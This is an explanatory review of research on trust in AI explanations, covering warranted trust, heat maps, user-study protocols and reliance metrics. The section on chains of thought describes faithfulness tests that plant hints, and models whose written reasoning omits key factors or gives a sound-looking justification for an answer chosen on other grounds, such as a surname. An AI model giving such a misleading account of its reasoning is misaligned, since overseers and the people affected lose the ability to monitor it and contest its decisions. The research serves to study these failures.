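Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues find that common types of explanation all leave something out, and that users may guess wrongly at what is missing. Suppose a heat map marks "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!". A user may conclude that the model responds to nationalities, when it responds to types of food. She will discover the mistake if she replaces "Mexican" with "fish". The paper therefore recommends letting people question a system repeatedly and correct their understanding as they find contradictions.

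Under this definition, faithfulness is "useful but not necessary". People accept each other's explanations without proof that they are correct, and the paper reinterprets several existing measures of faithfulness as searches for contradictions. This softens the earlier demand less than it seems to, since Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on strict faithfulness in 2020. Their test of whether an explanation was good enough was how closely it matched the model, whereas the later paper's test is whether the user's beliefs hold up.

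If most defendants from certain postcodes also have earlier convictions, the judge's belief that the model relies on convictions will fit nearly every case she sees, even if the model is using postcodes. That belief will fail for a defendant with a clean record from one of those postcodes, but she may not meet one for months. The safety that coherence provides therefore depends on how hard people look for contradictions. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues call this effort the "budget" and leave it to society or regulators to set.

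A loan officer who only wants to know when a score will be right may need only a well-tested mental model, even if the explanation behind it was partly wrong. Her trust would then be extrinsic. But a defendant who wants to challenge the grounds of a decision needs to know the actual grounds.

### Should doctors monitor AI less?

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations often justify more trust. They treat trust as the opposite of monitoring, so a doctor who trusts a diagnostic system relies on it without checking much. An explanation therefore fosters trust only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and thereby leads the doctor to check less. They think current explanations rarely do either. Tests on many cases establish how reliable a system is, and an explanation of one output adds little. Reading the explanation is also a way of monitoring. Pedeferri (2021), in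 *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*, summarises an earlier version of the argument, in which explainable AI could justify trust in a limited number of clinical situations.

In Ferrario and Loi's main example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. A heat map then shows him that the pixels that mattered most are far from the lesion, and he decides to follow his own judgement. The explanation makes him monitor the system more closely and trust this output less. However, his patients may have better reason to trust the doctor and the system as a pair, because he can catch some of its errors. Ferrario and Loi offer this as a conceptual argument and call for experiments to test it.

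Jacovi and colleagues could accept most of this, since they want explanations to produce distrust like the dermatologist's. They also don't define trust as the absence of monitoring, so on their account a doctor can trust a system and still check it. The remaining disagreement is over whether an explanation could ever justify checking less. The scoring example suggests that it could play a part. An explanation might show that the model does well on salaried applicants, and the bank could then confirm this with a test and stop reviewing those cases by hand. Ferrario and Loi would reply that the test justified the change, and that the bank could have run it without the explanation. That is true, but without the explanation the bank might not have known which groups to compare.

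The dermatologist also assumes that the heat map is right. If it marked the wrong pixels, he may have overruled a correct diagnosis. In *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say*, Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023) therefore propose that explanation methods should have their own contracts. A method that tells rejected applicants what they would have to change to get a loan should not also be trusted to reveal errors in the model. Natarajan and colleagues point out that critics have faulted two popular methods for not giving people advice they can act on, although the developers had never made clear that the methods were meant to do this. Their short paper does not describe how to test such a contract. The contract for the dermatologist's heat map might be that changing the marked pixels would change the diagnosis, which a developer could check.

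### When a model writes out its reasoning

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers can easily take it as an account of what produced the answer. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues had warned that explanations in ordinary language may strengthen people's habit of treating AI systems as if they had human minds.

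Researchers often test these chains by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes how they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again after adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The logic resembles that of the causal test for warranted trust.

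The 2025 paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against relying on a search for the relevant words, since a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Its experiments used three fairly small models, the largest with eight billion parameters. An omission can still matter to a user even if everything the model wrote was accurate. For example, a judge who reads a true account that leaves out the postcode is not much better off than one who reads a false account.

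Other researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and reports mixed results. One study found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one type of hint and one set of questions. Another found that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. A user therefore can't assume that findings about one model or task will hold for another. Jacovi and Goldberg expected much the same of explanations in 2020.

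Jacovi's own work on chains of thought addresses a different question, which is how to test programs that check written reasoning. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset for this purpose. Its main part contains 1,002 answers to 704 questions, broken into 3,360 steps. Annotators labelled whether each step was relevant, whether passages from Wikipedia supported its factual claims, and whether it followed logically from the earlier steps. In one example, a chain gives a wrong population for Texas and concludes that Texas has more people than California. The conclusion follows from the figures, so the annotators would mark the logic as correct and the Texas figure as wrong.

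Only 200 of the 1,002 answers were correct at every step, though some of the others may have contained true claims that the retrieved passages did not support. The answers came from models that developers have long since replaced, so the proportion is weak evidence about current ones. The programs that Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues tested had particular trouble judging whether a step followed logically.

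None of these labels records whether a step caused the answer. A model could choose an answer because of a professor's supposed opinion and then write a flawless argument for it, which would pass every check in REVEAL. This hardly matters if the user only wants the right answer, because a sound argument supports its conclusion however the model arrived at it, but it matters a great deal if the contract is fairness. A bank's model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's surname and then justify the refusal with accurate figures and valid steps.

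## How user studies should test trust

Researchers who want to know whether an explanation affects trust usually ask people to rate their trust on a questionnaire, and they count a higher score as a success. Miller objects that researchers seldom know whether participants ought to trust the model, so they cannot tell whether a higher score is an improvement. Jacovi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that participants in many of these studies risk nothing, so there is no trust to measure.

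### Something to lose

Suppose a researcher shows people one-line film reviews with a model's verdict on each, and asks how much they trust the model. Anyone can classify "a complete waste of two hours" without help, so the participants don't depend on the model, and nothing bad happens to them if it is wrong. The researcher therefore learns nothing from their answers about trust or about what the model can do.

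Jacovi and colleagues used ERASER, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations of language models, to illustrate the problem. They sorted the datasets by how much effort the task would take a person and by whether an error could do any harm. They measured effort by text length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Could an error do harm? |
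|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | No |
| CoS-E | Common-sense questions | 28 | No |
| MultiRC | Questions about a short passage | 303 | No |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 327 | Yes |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review favourable? | 774 | Yes |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about an article | 3,583 | Yes |
| Evidence Inference | Did a clinical trial find an effect? | 4,761 | Yes |

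Jacovi and colleagues set the threshold for effort at around 774 tokens, or a few minutes of reading, and concluded that only two or three of the seven tasks suit the study of trust. The count is presumably inexact because the film reviews fall right at the threshold. They describe these thresholds as heuristic. Length is a rough guide to effort, since a long review may give its verdict in the first sentence. They also accept that an easy task can require trust if the stakes are high.

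Experimenters can create a risk by having participants bet money. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants decided whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they had won. The stake is much smaller than a bank's loss on a bad loan, but it meets the definition because participants don't want to lose the money and know they might.

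The videos in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* are a less certain case. Some participants watched an automated car apparently fail to slow down for a pedestrian, which the researchers classed as a high-risk scenario. The participants were in no danger themselves, so on a strict reading of Jacovi and colleagues, they were judging whether the car was trustworthy rather than deciding whether to trust it.

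### Changing the model and measuring again

Even when participants face a risk, one measurement cannot show whether their trust is warranted. A loan officer who trusts a scoring model for its accuracy may give the same rating as one who likes the vendor's logo. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change what the model can really do, by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
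3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change in users' trust indicates the level of warranted trust. The protocol has no control group, but the paper's example of a polished interface suggests one in which only the interface changes.

In a hypothetical study, three groups of loan officers use a model that is right 80% of the time, and they learn after each practice case whether it was right. They then estimate how many of its next 100 predictions will be correct. The researcher changes something for two of the groups, gives everyone more practice cases and asks again.

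| What the researcher changes | Real accuracy afterwards | Expected before | Expected after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 75 | 77 | +2 |
| The model gets worse | 60% | 75 | 65 | −10 |
| The interface gets plainer | 80% | 75 | 72 | −3 |

In the group where nothing changed, the officers' expectations rose by 2 points, perhaps because they were getting used to the model. Compared with that group, the worse model lowered expectations by 12 points and the plainer interface by 5. The officers' trust therefore depended on both the model's capability and the interface's appearance. An average can also hide differences between people. The 12 points could mean that half the officers lowered their expectations by 24 and the other half noticed nothing.

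The test works only if people have some way to notice the change. If the officers had never learned whether the model was right, their trust would probably have stayed the same however bad the model became. The researcher might then conclude that their trust was unwarranted, when the experiment had given them no evidence that the model had changed. Small changes are also hard to notice. Over 20 cases, a model with 80% accuracy gets 16 right on average and one with 75% accuracy gets 15, a difference smaller than the usual variation between sets of 20 cases.

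Changing a model's capability may also change how its answers look. A weakened language model might write shorter or clumsier answers, and people might respond to the writing instead of the errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping length, format and tone the same. They should be more careful about standardizing the content of explanations, because a strange heat map, for example, may be good evidence that the model reasons badly.

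The protocol also doesn't specify how to measure trust. People's trust ratings may not match their behaviour, as happened in a study of reliance on AI described in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Miller recommends measuring both, since a designer would not want people to rely on a system they say they distrust.

### Studies that come close

In 2021 Jacovi and colleagues cited only two experiments on unwarranted trust, one of which found that even data scientists were prone to it. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 articles and found that most research in the field was still exploratory.

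Some researchers had nevertheless varied a system's reliability and measured the effect on trust. In a robot study by Kaniarasu and colleagues, which the systematic review describes, participants rated their trust at intervals and pressed buttons when it changed. The researchers then compared these reports with the robot's reliability at the time.

Miller describes a design by Huber and colleagues that tests explanations more directly. Participants use an explanation method to learn about two AI agents, one better than the other. They then choose which agent should do each new task, without seeing its answer first. If the explanations work, participants should choose the better agent more often. In a variant by Hussein and colleagues, participants choose between relying on the agent and doing the task themselves.

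*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compares a conventional planning program that is always right with three language-model planners that are right half the time. Participants rate their trust before and after using each one. They evaluate only two plans per planner, so they have little evidence for revising their trust.

Studies like these can confirm that trust responds to reliability, as the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues found. But unless they control for appearance, they cannot show how much of the trust has some other cause.

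### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also run a simulatability test, in which a person studies a model and its explanations and then predicts its outputs on new cases. Jacovi and colleagues consider this useful because the goal of trust is to anticipate a model's behaviour, but they warn against relying on it alone. The test assumes that trust exists and doesn't check for it. It also works one case at a time, so it cannot show whether a model protects privacy or treats groups fairly across thousands of decisions.

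Successful prediction also does not prove that trust is warranted. An officer who judges scoring models by their interfaces can predict which model's scores will be right, but only as long as the better models have the better interfaces.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulatability tests need many participants, which makes it expensive to compare many explanation methods. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the people with language models. They tested concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal workings through ideas that people can recognize, often shown as lists of related words. The stand-in first receives a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the model. It then sees examples of the model's predictions, with or without explanations, and finally has to predict the model's outputs on new texts with no explanation.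 Its score is

score = (new texts on which the stand-in's guess matches the model's output) ÷ (all new texts)

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the stand-in and ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and other settings for about $7. Three methods of extracting concepts ranked above giving no explanation, and two ranked below it. Two versions of Gemini produced similar rankings.

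When the real category names were visible, however, explanations made no clear difference. One task was to work out people's professions from short biographies, which GPT-4o-mini could apparently do without explanations. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues therefore also ran versions with anonymous labels, such as "Class_0" instead of "Surgeon", and explanations helped in those versions.

Poché later examined both versions in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which Jacovi did not co-author. The team chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant a stand-in that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task and the category names, so they must have shared many of the model's mistakes without learning anything about the model. In the anonymous version,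 a dummy explanation that only revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" beat every real method, though it contained no information about how the model worked.

A stand-in can show, at best, that an explanation contains information that helps predict a model. It cannot trust anything by Jacovi's definition, because it has nothing to lose if it guesses wrong. *ConSim* cites the heat-map experiments by Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues to argue that people's sensitivity to superficial features is one reason to avoid human studies. But that sensitivity helps determine whether a loan officer's trust is warranted, and a stand-in may not share it. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order as stand-ins do, and they present stand-ins as an approximation that could justify later studies with people.

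### A false explanation that helps

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg showed this in 2020 with an imaginary system whose heat maps have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions show only that convincing explanations tend to accompany correct outputs, and are no evidence that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning.

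Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before the 2021 definition, but these users' trust would probably be warranted under it if the contract is correctness. If the model got worse, users would see more highlighted punctuation and trust it less. The heat map works like a light that turns green when the model is right. It helps an officer choose which scores to follow but gives her no true information about the model's reasoning, so an actual light would be less misleading. A study of decisions can therefore support a claim about reliance, but researchers need a separate test for any claim about the model's reasoning.

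Meaningless heat maps have also helped people in a real experiment, for a different reason. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw the model's verdict with a random heat map accepted it more often than those who saw the verdict alone, and they also made better decisions. The random map could not have shown them when the model was right, but the model was consistently better than the participants, so they gained by following it more often.

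### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

When a model is often wrong, a study can't judge trust only by whether people follow the model more often. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. For every question, they prepared a right and a wrong answer in the same format, and they varied whether Theta gave an explanation or links to sources. This design resembles Jacovi's protocol applied one answer at a time.

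In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 people, in five groups of 25, each judge eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. This study's rates for wrong answers are calculated from its published accuracy figures.

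| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | +7.6 |
| | Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | +16.6 |
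| | Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | +12.4 |
| | The model's full written reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | +20.8 |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though people clicked on them only about 28% of the time. People with no extra information preferred the wrong answers, probably because those answers matched what many of them already believed. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

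Some explanations did expose errors. For instance, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right from wrong, but the table shows that people who saw the full written reasoning did this just as well. They also accepted more answers of both kinds, so showing both sides is better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the difference in overall accuracy between the best groups (60.4%) and the group that saw only the answer (53.8%) could easily be due to chance.

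The two studies also paid participants differently. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, whereas Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the smaller study by Palod and colleagues is the better test of trust because its participants had something to lose.

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. They calculated how often a person gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations did this about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about the models' errors that was missing from the explanations.

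People judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when an uncertain answer began with something like "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting matching cases from an experiment that had varied the wording, not by running a new one. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

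### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition doesn't separate two mistakes. A person may follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

They separate these by looking only at cases where the person's own first judgement differs from the system's advice. Her reliance level is the share of those cases in which she follows the system. Appropriate reliance is the level that an ideal decision-maker would choose with the same information. They then compare four scores:

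- *R*₀, from always following whichever of the two is better overall
- *R*, from the ideal decision-maker
- *R*ₘ, from an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the system as often as the real person does
- *B*, from the real person

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose an officer disagrees with the scoring model about 100 applicants, 50 salaried and 50 self-employed. The model is right about 45 of the salaried applicants and 5 of the self-employed, and she is right about the rest. She would make 50 correct decisions whether she always followed the model or always ignored it. An ideal officer would follow it only for salaried applicants and get 90 right.

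The real officer follows the model for 30 applicants in each group and gets 50 right. An ideal officer who also had to follow it 60 times would do so for all 50 salaried applicants and 10 of the self-employed, and get 82 right. The reliance loss is (90 − 82) ÷ 40 = 0.2 and the discrimination loss is (82 − 50) ÷ 40 = 0.8, so most of the real officer's loss comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

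Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. People followed the AI system somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did, so a general warning to trust the system less would not have helped much.

These measures evaluate decisions made with one particular model, while Jacovi's causal test concerns what would happen if the model changed, so they can give different results. If a model is better than an officer on every case, she loses nothing by always following it, and her reliance is appropriate. But if she follows it because of the logo, her trust is unwarranted. Another officer might follow every model slightly too often but cut back whenever one gets worse. Her trust passes the causal test despite some reliance loss.

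A researcher could combine the two approaches by calculating both losses, making the model worse for one kind of applicant, and calculating them again. After having time to see the results, an officer whose trust was warranted would follow the model less for those applicants and about as often as before for everyone else. An officer who trusted the model because she liked the logo would keep following it as often as before, and her losses would rise.
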